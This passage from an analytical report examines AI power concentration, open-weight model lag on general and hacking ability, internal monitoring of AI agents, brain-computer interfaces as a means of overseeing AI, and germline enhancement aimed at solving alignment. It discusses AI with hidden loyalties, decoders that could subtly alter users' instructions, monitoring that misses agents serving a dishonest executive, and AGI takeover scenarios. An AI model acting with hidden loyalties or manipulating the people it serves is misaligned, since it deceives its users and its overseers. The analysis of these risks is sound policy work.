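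The figure depends on Claude's judgement of its own work, so the rise is more informative than the exact level. The figure also doesn't show how much faster research became. If Claude had done its 26 percent instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have been about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR thought AI itself explained much of the speedup. The research still needs people, which is some protection against a secret plot, but the share of work that needs them is falling quickly.

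### Why safety and equal access conflict

Suppose a model can write working attacks on hospital software. If its developer publishes the weights, criminals can download them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the files. If the developer releases the model to no one, neither criminals nor hospitals can use it. If the developer gives it to fifty large organisations, they can fix their own software while small hospitals, foreign governments and opposition parties wait. The developer has the model in all three cases, and the more cautious it is, the fewer others do.

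A company has options between publishing a model's weights and releasing nothing. For example, it can let everyone use the model on its servers and block dangerous requests. The public then gets most of the benefit, but the company decides what counts as dangerous and can cut off anyone's access.

A company can also weaken specific skills in a model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). That's a sensible compromise, though anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try to train the skill back in.

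The same conflict affects information about AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR study how fast its research was going but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details that could speed up other developers. Speeding them up is a real safety concern, but removing the evidence also keeps the public from checking how far ahead the company is.

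### How far behind the public is

Open-weight models are a useful minimum for what the public can get, because no company can withdraw them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag by finding when a publicly released closed model first reached each one's score on a general index. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier.

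The lag seems to be longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

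| Comparison | How far behind |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, when its weights came out on 4 November | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, on 3 December | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 3 December | 177 days |
| Open-weight models on Epoch AI's general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
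| GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Kimi's lag grew by one day per day over the 29 days because no better open-weight model came out. As Raschka notes, the figures also leave out private models. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, the best open-weight model is about six months behind what the developer's own staff use.

Restricting a model can give companies time to fix many flaws before open-weight models match it. With a lag of four to seven months, a model restricted in April would have open-weight equals between August and November. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) therefore goes a bit too far in arguing that open-weight models had caught up so much that restricting Claude Mythos Preview no longer made much sense.

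They also have to get the fixes to users, because a fix can help attackers until people install it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users.

By late October, security researchers had disclosed so many critical flaws that people were calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw this as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but he also thought the heavy load on security staff suggested that the system was working.

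### Why a lag of three months could be decisive

Open-weight models can stay the same number of months behind the strongest models while the gap in ability grows. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. At the current rate, a model three months ahead can do tasks about 1.7 times as long. The table shows what would happen if progress sped up and that lag in months stayed the same.

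| Time for task length to double | Advantage with a 3-month lead | Advantage with a 6.5-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 3.1 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 9.5 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 91 times |

The lag in the last row would be the difference between a model that can work alone for a day and one that can work alone for three months. Chip shortages, or the time experiments take, could prevent such rapid progress. Open-weight developers could also speed up by using AI in their own research. But if the leaders stopped selling their best models, other developers could not learn from those models' answers, and the lag might grow.

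A temporary lead can also have permanent effects. A company might extend its lead by using its better model to build the next one sooner. A group that used a three-month lead to take control of a government would not give up that control when others caught up. But building an army of robots takes much longer than three months, so a short lead is most dangerous where software alone is enough, as in hacking and persuasion, or where a government has already automated its weapons.

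### Why the same model does not give people the same power

Even with no lag, most people could not run the best models on a large scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. If each took up only half a byte, the model would fill the memory of nearly fifty 32-gigabyte laptops. People can rent a share of a server instead, but then the number of copies they can run depends on how much money they have.

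If one copy of an AI model cost $2 an hour to run, running it day and night would cost $17,520 a year, which a local newspaper might be able to afford. Ten thousand copies would cost about $175 million a year, which a large AI company could afford but the newspaper could not. With the same model, the company could investigate ten thousand questions in the time the newspaper took to investigate one.

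Running more copies of a model helps a lot when a job splits into separate parts, such as checking a million files for flaws, and less when each step depends on the one before. Some dangerous acts need little computing power, as the $1,000 Firefox attacks show, but running a government department or a weapons programme with AI would need far more.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries. Per person, the United States has received about 75 times as much as those other countries. A few companies own much of the American share, so most Americans don't control any of it.

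### What could make access safer and more equal

Giving a dangerous model to defenders first is reasonable if the restriction has an end date. For hacking skills, the time open-weight models take to catch up with the strongest models suggests a limit of roughly four to seven months. After that, attackers may have something as good, and the restriction mostly holds back defenders who were not given access. Early access also needs to extend beyond large companies, because small hospitals, poorer countries and volunteers who maintain widely used software need time to prepare too.

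Public computing centres could help universities, courts and newspapers run more copies of AI models, but the centres would have to keep growing to maintain their share of computing power. If the world's AI computing power doubled every nine months, as newly added capacity does now, a public centre that started with 1 percent of it and didn't grow would have 0.06 percent after three years. Paying for people to rent computing power might work better than building a centre once. But if a government alone decided who could use public computing, it could cut off its critics.

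Rules on internal use matter more for preventing a coup than limits on release, because a developer can still use a model it keeps off the market. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to check models for hidden loyalties and to train them not to help anyone seize power, including the company's own leaders. A company could also require several people to approve large internal projects, and keep a record of those projects that managers cannot alter.

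Anthropic already monitors its agents. According to IT之家, its software blocked about 1 in 47,000 of the more than one billion actions it checked in August. Another system flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and people review the 50 or so most urgent. This monitoring helps catch agents that misbehave, but it may be less effective when an agent is doing what a dishonest executive asked.

Limits on training would constrain developers as well as the public. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to stop at agreed limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would rely partly on pretraining loss, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later, so a company could stay within the limit and still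 make its model much more capable. A pause by the leading companies would also let open-weight models catch up, which would reduce the concentration of power but use up the time that defenders were supposed to have.

Outside evaluators can check what a company says about itself. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This is probably the most promising change so far, but the company would still decide whether to let them in. A law could give evaluators a right of access and let them report evidence they could not publish to a regulator.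 It should have them look for misuse by the company's leaders as well as dangerous behaviour by its models.

Davidson and his co-authors also favour sharing the strongest capabilities among several institutions when releasing them to everyone would be too dangerous. A parliament, a court and rival companies could then check one another. If each institution with the model had an even chance of detecting a plot, five working independently would all miss it only 3 percent of the time. But if each stored its own copy, with a 5 percent chance of theft a year, the yearly chance of at least one copy being stolen would be 23 percent. It would therefore be better to let them use the model on a few well-protected servers, provided that no single company or minister could cut off their access.

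Shared access does less to address the problem Drago and Laine describe, because an employer can run the same model without its workers. To keep a share of the income, workers would need to own part of the AI or the chips, or have enough political power to tax the owners.

### Whether enhancing people could offset the gap

Brain and gene enhancement is far too slow to close a gap like this. A child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 would turn 18 in 2045, a wait more than 70 times as long as the time by which open-weight models currently lag behind the strongest ones. No brain implant has improved a healthy person's thinking. Stimulants work the same day, but their effects are small, and staff at AI companies can take them too.

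Suppose, generously, that a safe treatment made 100 million workers 20 percent more productive tomorrow. If each works 1,800 hours a year, the gain would equal 36 billion hours of work a year. AI that was as productive as a person and cost $2 an hour could supply the same amount for $72 billion a year. That is expensive enough that enhancing a whole country would matter for a while. But the owners of AI could buy more hours every year as prices fell, and they could direct all of those hours towards one goal, while 100 million people with different interests would not all work towards the same one.

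Enhancement could still help people resist a concentration of power by making them harder to deceive. A more capable judge or auditor might notice a hidden loyalty in an AI model that others had missed. This would help only if the judge had the authority to act on it and the auditor could examine the model.

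## Linking brains to AI as a way to stay in control

Most enhancements would leave people competing with AI. Some of the AI industry's best-known figures want to connect human brains to AI instead, so that people keep a role after machines think faster and better than humans do.

### The merge argument

Elon Musk argues that people need a faster link to computers even if AI is friendly. He said in 2018 that Neuralink's purpose was to let people be "symbiotic with AI", because "we have a bandwidth problem" and communicating through fingers is too slow (quoted in Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). Bandwidth here means how much information passes between a person and a computer each second. *Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes him as saying that "even under a benign AI, we will be left behind", but that a brain link would give people "the option to go along for the ride".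 This is a more modest aim than control, because people could go along with AI without directing it.

Musk presented the idea in 2017 through Wait But Why's explainer *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He expected healthy people to be getting implants within eight to ten years, according to MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It*. The ten years end in 2027, and surgeons still implant these devices almost exclusively in people with severe paralysis.

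Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a different argument the same year in *The Merge*. He reasons that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become "one team". He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". It could involve electrodes in the brain, or people could just become close friends with a chatbot. In the alternative he describes, humans serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

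The Nation (2026) reads the essay as offering only those two outcomes. Others are possible, such as AI that stays a tool, or an agreement not to build the most dangerous kinds. Altman calls for worldwide coordination, and governments that could coordinate well enough to manage a merge might also be able to limit AI directly.

### Merge Labs

Altman has since co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to pursue the idea. It launched publicly in January 2026 with about $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* reports a valuation of roughly $850 million.

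Merge Labs wants to connect with nerve cells through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information with ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain. One way would be to give nerve cells a protein that changes how they reflect sound when they fire. A device outside the brain tissue could then detect the firing without a wire next to each cell, though someone would first have to get the protein into the cells safely. The company seems to be at an early stage. Built In Vancouver's *Merge Labs* lists 32 employees, with vacancies for a specialist in growing nerve cells and another in how the immune system reacts to proteins.

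In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI explains why it invested in the company. It argues that computing advances whenever people gain "a more direct way to express intent", and that brain-computer interfaces would give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. OpenAI expects AI to interpret what users want from "limited and noisy signals", and it will work with Merge Labs on AI models for scientific research. These are reasons to expect a useful product, but OpenAI does not claim that the product would keep AI under human control.

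For a brain link to do that, several things would have to be true:

- Slow communication is what stops people from directing AI.
- A link could carry meaningful information much faster than speech or typing does.
- People could understand what came through the link well enough to judge it.
- The person would steer the AI, and not the other way round.

### How fast people can communicate

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,024 possibilities.

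Their simplest example is a fast typist, who produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. A reader of English can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count because it doesn't change the text.

To test whether finger movement is what slows the typist down, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits per second. This was about as slow as typing, even though it required little movement.

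| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The rates vary tenfold, so "10 bits per second" is only a rough figure. The speaking figure is three times the listening figure largely because it was calculated with less allowance for how predictable language is. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives an even lower rate of 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental process that selects what to attend to. All these rates are tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits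 per second that the senses gather.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes connected them, so he could use a telephone instead. Neuralink's best users already reach about that rate in cursor tests, and people manage 10 to 12 bits per second in laboratory movement tasks. If users with newer implants reached 50 bits per second in the same cursor tests, the prediction would be wrong.

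### Replies to the estimate

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which involves most of the nervous system's neurons. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) report the objection but still use the figure of 10 bits per second for language, reading and deliberate choice. Sauerbrei told the New York Times that the case for the limit was close to airtight for conscious tasks (Zimmer, 2024). Deciding whether to approve an AI system's plan is a deliberate choice, unlike keeping one's balance on a bicycle, which may well take far more than 10 bits per second.

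In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, gives a good reason to want more electrodes anyway. He compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a detailed picture to read a number plate only a few characters long. A person's choices may be similarly simple but still hard to pick out of noisy brain activity. He also argues that people want to see and move, not just exchange decisions with a machine. That matters a great deal to patients, but it doesn't help anyone supervise AI.

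People may also have more to express than they can get out. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) argues that people can compute far more than they can communicate, which leaves "a backlog of conclusions" in their minds, while computers can share results about as fast as they produce them. But much of the brain's computing goes into seeing, hearing and moving, and produces no conclusions that anyone would want to send. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster internal stream of plans or ideas remains possible, though nobody has measured one.

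Moderate gains are more likely. The average person in the typing data Zimmer describes typed 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method. Someone who dictated at 160 words a minute would communicate three times as fast without surgery. People have been able to dictate to computers for years, but this has not given them noticeably more control over AI.

### Whether a faster link would add understanding

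Supervising AI mostly means taking in what it has done, which people do slowly. Xie and Alanwar give a typical reading speed of 238 words a minute. If an AI agent writes 50 words a second, or 3,000 a minute, one person can read about 8 percent of its output. A brain link that doubled reading speed without loss of understanding would raise that to 16 percent. With a hundred agents to watch, the same person could read only 0.16 percent.

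The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that implants would help healthy people much. In a passage reproduced in *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he argues that they could get most of the benefits at far less risk by using their eyes and hands with an ordinary computer. An implant would have to compete with the retina, which already sends nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex, which is very good at interpreting them. Bostrom also thought the brain was probably limited in other ways, according to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the book.

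Serruya makes a similar point in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* by comparing humans with bonobos. Bonobos' eyes, ears and hands carry information in and out about as fast as ours do, so the human ability to understand a contract comes from the brain rather than from faster input and output.

Sending ideas straight into a person's brain is difficult because no two people store them in the same way. Xie and Alanwar describe research that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people for a common noun such as "penguin". People can still communicate in words because each listener supplies their own meaning. A device that bypassed words would have to learn how each user's brain represents concepts such as "penguin", "liability" and "acceptable risk".

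Skills may be even harder to transfer. Jiang points out that a pianist calibrates their own hands, muscles and hearing over years of practice, and a pattern copied from the pianist's brain would have to suit the recipient's. Stimulation might speed up learning but couldn't replace it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas into a brain.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wants to make people much more intelligent but has little hope of doing so by linking them to computers. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (written as TsviBT), he says the basic problem is that nobody knows how to write code that would do something useful for neurons. A calculator implanted in the brain would add little, because people can already use a handheld one. To improve someone's judgement, the computer would have to take half-formed thoughts from the brain and return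 something that helped finish them.

He sees more promise in using electrodes to add connections between parts of the same brain, since evolution has already produced neurons that can work together. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and his informed guess is that a major effect on problem solving would probably need more than a million. Reaching a million from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes would take about ten doublings, or 20 years if the number doubled every two years. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, which would be intolerable at that scale. If Merge Labs' molecules work, they could avoid that damage, but the company would still need to know which signals to send.

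### Who would steer whom

A person linked to a much faster AI could slow it down. Suppose a job involves 1,000 decisions and the AI takes a tenth of a second to make each one. Alone, it finishes in 100 seconds. If a person takes two seconds to confirm each decision, the job takes 35 minutes. A brain link that halved the confirmation time would cut that to about 18 minutes, still 11 times as long as the AI would take alone. A company whose rivals had dropped the confirmations would be under pressure to drop them too.

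Zheng and Meister mention that when machines play StarCraft against people, the organisers limit the machines to a pace humans can sustain. When companies and armies compete with each other, no one imposes such a limit unless governments do.

The person could instead confirm only the ten most important decisions, which would bring the total to two minutes. Choosing what to check therefore saves far more time than a faster link does. But if the AI chooses, it has a lot of influence over the outcome. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, that people can switch their attention very quickly, as a driver does between the mirrors and the speedometer. A supervisor needs the same freedom to look anywhere, and a better screen could provide it.

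An AI that interprets brain signals also has to infer what the user means. A 1,000-word contract contains about 5,000 bits, at one bit per character. Someone who describes it for ten seconds at 10 bits per second supplies 100 bits, or 2 percent, and the AI fills in the rest. That can work well, as it does with a good lawyer who knows the client, but it depends on the AI sharing the user's goals. Ensuring that it does is the alignment problem the link was meant to help with, and a faster connection to an AI with other goals would only give that AI faster access to the user.

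Altman's own essay contains a warning about this, because in all of its examples software steers the person. He believes the merge has already begun, and his evidence is that phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and he has a hard time resisting the algorithms himself.

A brain link would give its operator more information about the user. Jiang's list of what a better implant might read, besides deliberate instructions, includes attention, emotion, fatigue and words that the user considers but decides not to say. Some of this is already possible. Awesome Capital's *Inner speech in motor cortex* (2025) summarises an experiment in which researchers decoded some of the words that four people said silently to themselves while counting or recalling a sequence. The team also demonstrated ways to stop a speech implant from decoding inner speech by accident. Jiang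 proposes that nothing should count as the user's expression until the user has confirmed it. This rule is sensible, but it limits how fast the user can communicate through the implant.

Writing to the brain is a greater concern than reading from it. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), a paper from MIT, describes how doctors already control Parkinson's symptoms with stimulators that adjust to the patient's brain signals. A device that could make a healthy person feel more confident or less worried could also make them less inclined to object to an AI system's plan, and they might mistake the change for their own opinion. Other people would also find this influence harder to see than an advertisement with the same aim.

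### The best case for a link

People who favour merging can reply that the alternatives are also bad. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. Its author expects society to accept the risks of AI instead, and finds it hard to see how people will keep their grasp on the world without merging with machines to some degree. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, Trent McConaghy explains his plan to speed up BCI development so that humans can compete with superintelligence, which he calls "bci/acc".

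A link could help with oversight even if it never carried more than 10 bits per second, because some of that information is hard to get any other way. The brain often registers a mistake before a person can say what is wrong. Someone supervising a surgical robot might stop it a fraction of a second sooner if the robot could detect that signal. The benefit would be smallest for slow, complicated judgements, such as whether an AI company's safety plan is adequate, where a first reaction is often wrong.

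Brain signals might also help developers teach AI what people value. People can often recognise a good answer without being able to explain why, and a recording of their brain's response could add detail to a thumbs up. Xie and Alanwar mention research in which brain scans improved a model's reasoning, which gives the idea some support. But people's reactions can differ from their considered views, as when someone on a diet craves cake, and developers would need to train on the considered views.

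Two people could also link their brains to each other. Benson-Tilsen thinks this might need only about a hundredth as many connections as improving a single brain. He thinks it is worth trying, though he is unsure it would make anyone much better at hard philosophical problems. A pair of safety researchers who could share half-formed ideas would be useful well before a full merge with AI was possible.

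These are good reasons to fund research. They support a modest tool for supervisors, which is much less than Musk and Altman hope for.

### Who owns the link

The two best-funded attempts to link healthy people to AI come from companies run or co-founded by people who also lead AI companies. Musk runs both the AI developer xAI and Neuralink, which raised $650 million in June 2025 at a $9 billion valuation, according to Dataconomy. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge Labs "in a personal capacity", according to OpenAI. Before the launch, pinishv reported that he would invest none of his own money and leave daily operations to Alex Blania, another co-founder. But OpenAI made the largest single investment in Merge Labs' seed round, Dataconomy reports, and will supply the company with AI tools.

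If brain links become useful, a company that owned both the link and the AI could make them work best together and charge rivals for access. Replacing an implant may take an operation, while switching chatbots takes a minute. The company's recordings of its users' brains would add to its advantage. According to a later version of *Superintelligence Superintimate*, a model trained on many people's brain recordings might cut the setup for a new user from hours to minutes. The company with the most users would then have the best model for decoding brain signals, which would attract more users.

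Such a company could also tamper with what its users say. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI with hidden loyalties, which would be especially hard to notice in a decoder. If the decoder slightly changed a minister's instructions to favour its owner, the minister might assume she had worded them badly.

None of this gives Musk or Altman much extra power yet. If Zheng and Meister are right, an owner who got an implant would gain little over a rival who spoke to an AI through a good microphone. AI companies also don't own the whole industry, since the first implant that doctors could prescribe came from Neuracle in Shanghai. AI models and the computing power to run many copies of them remain a much larger source of power than any connection to the brain.

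Governments still have time to make rules before many people depend on brain implants. They could require implants to work with any company's AI, as phones work with any network. They could also require the decoder to run on hardware that the user controls and to keep a record of what it sends. A device that only needs to read from the brain should not be able to write to it. A firm that sells both the AI and the implant will have little reason to do any of this voluntarily.

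Rules like these would protect the people who have a link, but even a successful implant would probably take decades to reach most people. If it did keep its users in control of AI, everyone else would have to hope that those users took their interests into account.

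## Raising human intelligence to solve the alignment problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, would rather make people smarter than link them to AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that AI much more capable than humans would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods. They want governments to halt frontier AI development first. Researchers more intelligent than anyone now alive could then spend years or decades working out how to align such an AI before anybody tried to build one.

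### Why today's researchers may not be good enough

Yudkowsky and Soares believe the alignment problem has a solution, but they think today's researchers are too easily fooled to know when they have found it. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they were about to turn lead into gold and had no sense of how little they understood. In most sciences, researchers can learn from such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a failed attempt to align a superintelligent AI would leave nobody to learn from it.

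A few scientists have got hard things right with little evidence. Einstein worked out general relativity long before satellite clocks confirmed it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it did. They also think such people would be easier to trust than AI because their brains and emotions would be ordinary human ones.

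The two examples Yudkowsky and Soares give offer mixed support. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory that failed, and von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why they want people more intelligent than either man. But nobody has observed such people, so the claim that bad judgement would fade as intelligence rose is a guess.

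Smarter people might also reduce the danger without solving alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that they could design better treaties and professional rules. Smarter people might speed up medicine and other sciences so much that society would have less reason to gamble on AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan very uncertain and want other approaches tried too. They say it cannot work during an AI race, because enhanced researchers could not produce a safe design in six years while companies hurried to build an unsafe one. They accept that people may reasonably fear that whoever gets the enhancement will seize power. They expect the risk to be manageable if those people are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives.

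### Methods that might add 30 points or more

Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on AI alignment, much of it at MIRI, before turning to human intelligence amplification (HIA). "Strong" HIA usually means a gain of 30 to 50 IQ points. In the overview he published as TsviBT, he sets a higher target, which is to have many people 7 standard deviations (SD) above the mean, an IQ of 205.

On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion is that far above average, so there is about a 1 in 100 chance that such a person is alive today. No IQ test can measure ability at that level, so the target specifies how rare these people would be, but nobody knows what they could do.

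Apart from brain implants, he considers these main ways to change the brain or replace it with a simulation:

| Method | How it would work | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Scan a brain, simulate it on a computer and improve the software | Nobody understands the slower processes in neurons, and a partial success could itself be dangerous AI |
| Gene editing in adults | Change variants linked to intelligence in living brain cells | Many cells would miss the edits, and childhood learning periods are over |
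| Germline engineering | Make a baby from a cell with many favourable variants | Nobody can yet reliably prepare such a cell to develop into a healthy baby |
| Signalling molecules | Use the body's own chemical signals to restore childlike learning | Side effects are unknown, and lost connections may not grow back |
| Neuron transplants | Add more than 100 million neurons grown in a laboratory | Surgery is risky, and the new cells may not connect usefully |

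Some of these methods look weak even if they work. Transplanting a hundred million neurons would add only about 0.1 percent to the brain's roughly 86 billion, so it would help much only if a few extra cells in the right place had a large effect. Benson-Tilsen thinks that, optimistically, gene editing could raise an adult's intelligence by at most 2 or 3 standard deviations. He dismisses stimulants, brain training and ordinary brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce".

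He prefers germline engineering because it copies what already works in nature. Unlike someone inventing a new drug or implant, genetics researchers can compare the genes and test results of huge numbers of living people, so they can identify useful variants without understanding how each one affects the brain.

### How germline engineering could reach 50 points

Picking the best of ten embryos raises the child's polygenic score by only about 1.1 SD on average. Benson-Tilsen wants to raise it by 10 SD. No realistic number of embryos would achieve that in a single round of selection, so a laboratory would have to assemble the genome in stages.

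One way is to choose whole chromosomes. Each parent has two copies of 23 chromosomes and passes on one of each pair, more or less at random. If a laboratory could always choose the copy with the better score, and the chromosomes contributed equally, the 46 choices would raise the child's score by about 3.8 SD (0.56 × √46, where 0.56 is the average advantage of the better of two random draws).

A second way, iterated meiotic selection, could have a larger effect. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and passes on a single set. Technicians would induce meiosis in a dish, keep the cells with the best scores, combine them and repeat. Benson-Tilsen estimates very roughly that this could provide 10 SD of selection in a few months for about $100,000, once someone learns to produce the right cells. A third way is to edit many genetic variants directly.

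A gain in the score is worth less than the same gain in IQ, because the score predicts IQ imperfectly. The score he uses explains a little over 12 percent of the variance in IQ. He rounds this down to one ninth, whose square root is one third:

10 SD × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 SD, or about 50 IQ points

That would be ten times the gain from using a similar score to pick the best of ten embryos, but less than half of his 7 SD target. To reach 7 SD with the same amount of selection, the score would have to explain about half the variance in IQ. Herasight's best estimate of its own score's correlation with IQ within families is 0.45, which would give 4.5 SD.

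If enhanced children averaged an IQ of 150 and varied as much as other people do, about 1 in 8,000 would exceed 205 by chance. Producing a thousand such people would take about 8 million births, or roughly 90 years of American IVF births at the present rate. The odds would be much better with able parents. If a couple's children would average 130 without selection, the same 50-point gain would raise the average to 180, and about 1 in 100 would exceed 205.

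These sums assume that thousands of small genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range researchers have observed. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* about germline engineering calls that a grave error, because unexpected side effects could take decades to appear. Benson-Tilsen expects safety to limit how far anyone should push a trait. For example, hundreds of variants that each slightly increase brain size could together make a birth dangerous, even though each may be harmless on its own.

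According to Benson-Tilsen, the main technical bottleneck is the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks on DNA that help determine which genes are active. Sperm and eggs carry particular patterns of these marks, and a cell with an excellent genome but the wrong marks could fail to become a healthy baby. A hopeful estimate in the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong germline enhancement technically possible within five or ten years.

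### A small fund with a different aim

Philanthropists have so far offered much less than that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, opened a funding round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" with a budget of $2 million to $4 million. It planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November 2026. Benson-Tilsen is one of the people advising it on which projects to support.

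Even if the whole budget went to germline engineering, it would cover between 0.2 and 2 percent of the estimated cost. Merge Labs raised at least sixty times as much in its seed round as the fund is offering.

The fund also hopes that greater intelligence will help humans "keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically", so that AI doesn't replace them. Yudkowsky and Soares need only a group of researchers good enough to solve alignment during a halt. Keeping pace would require most people to stay useful while AI kept improving, which is much harder. A person born with an extra 50 IQ points gets that gain once, whereas AI companies release better models every few months and can run thousands of copies of each.

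The money might still do some good. The round funds both technical work and philosophical research on how people should use enhancement, and a few million dollars pays for more research in philosophy than in stem-cell biology.

### Whether enhanced people could arrive in time

Suppose the work were fully funded in 2027 and the biology took ten years. Children born in 2037 would turn 20 in 2057. If they then solved alignment in ten years, they would finish in 2067, 40 years after the work began.

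Benson-Tilsen concedes in the *FAQ* that germline engineering is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. By AGI he means an AI that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation, which is a stronger standard than having the full range of human abilities. He replies that nobody should be very sure AGI will come that soon, and that even a modest chance of a longer wait makes the work worthwhile.

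He illustrates this with a constant yearly chance of AGI. At 5 percent a year, the chance that AGI has not arrived is 12.9 percent after 40 years (0.95⁴⁰) and 7.7 percent after 50 (0.95⁵⁰). If enhancement would save the world in year 50, and extra funding brought that forward to year 40, the funding would lower the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points. At 10 percent a year, the reduction is about 1 point.

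The calculation assumes that AGI kills everyone if it comes before the rescue, that the rescue always works, and that the yearly chance never changes. It also assumes that money can buy a whole decade. The last column of the table relaxes only the second assumption, giving the rescue a 10 percent chance of working.

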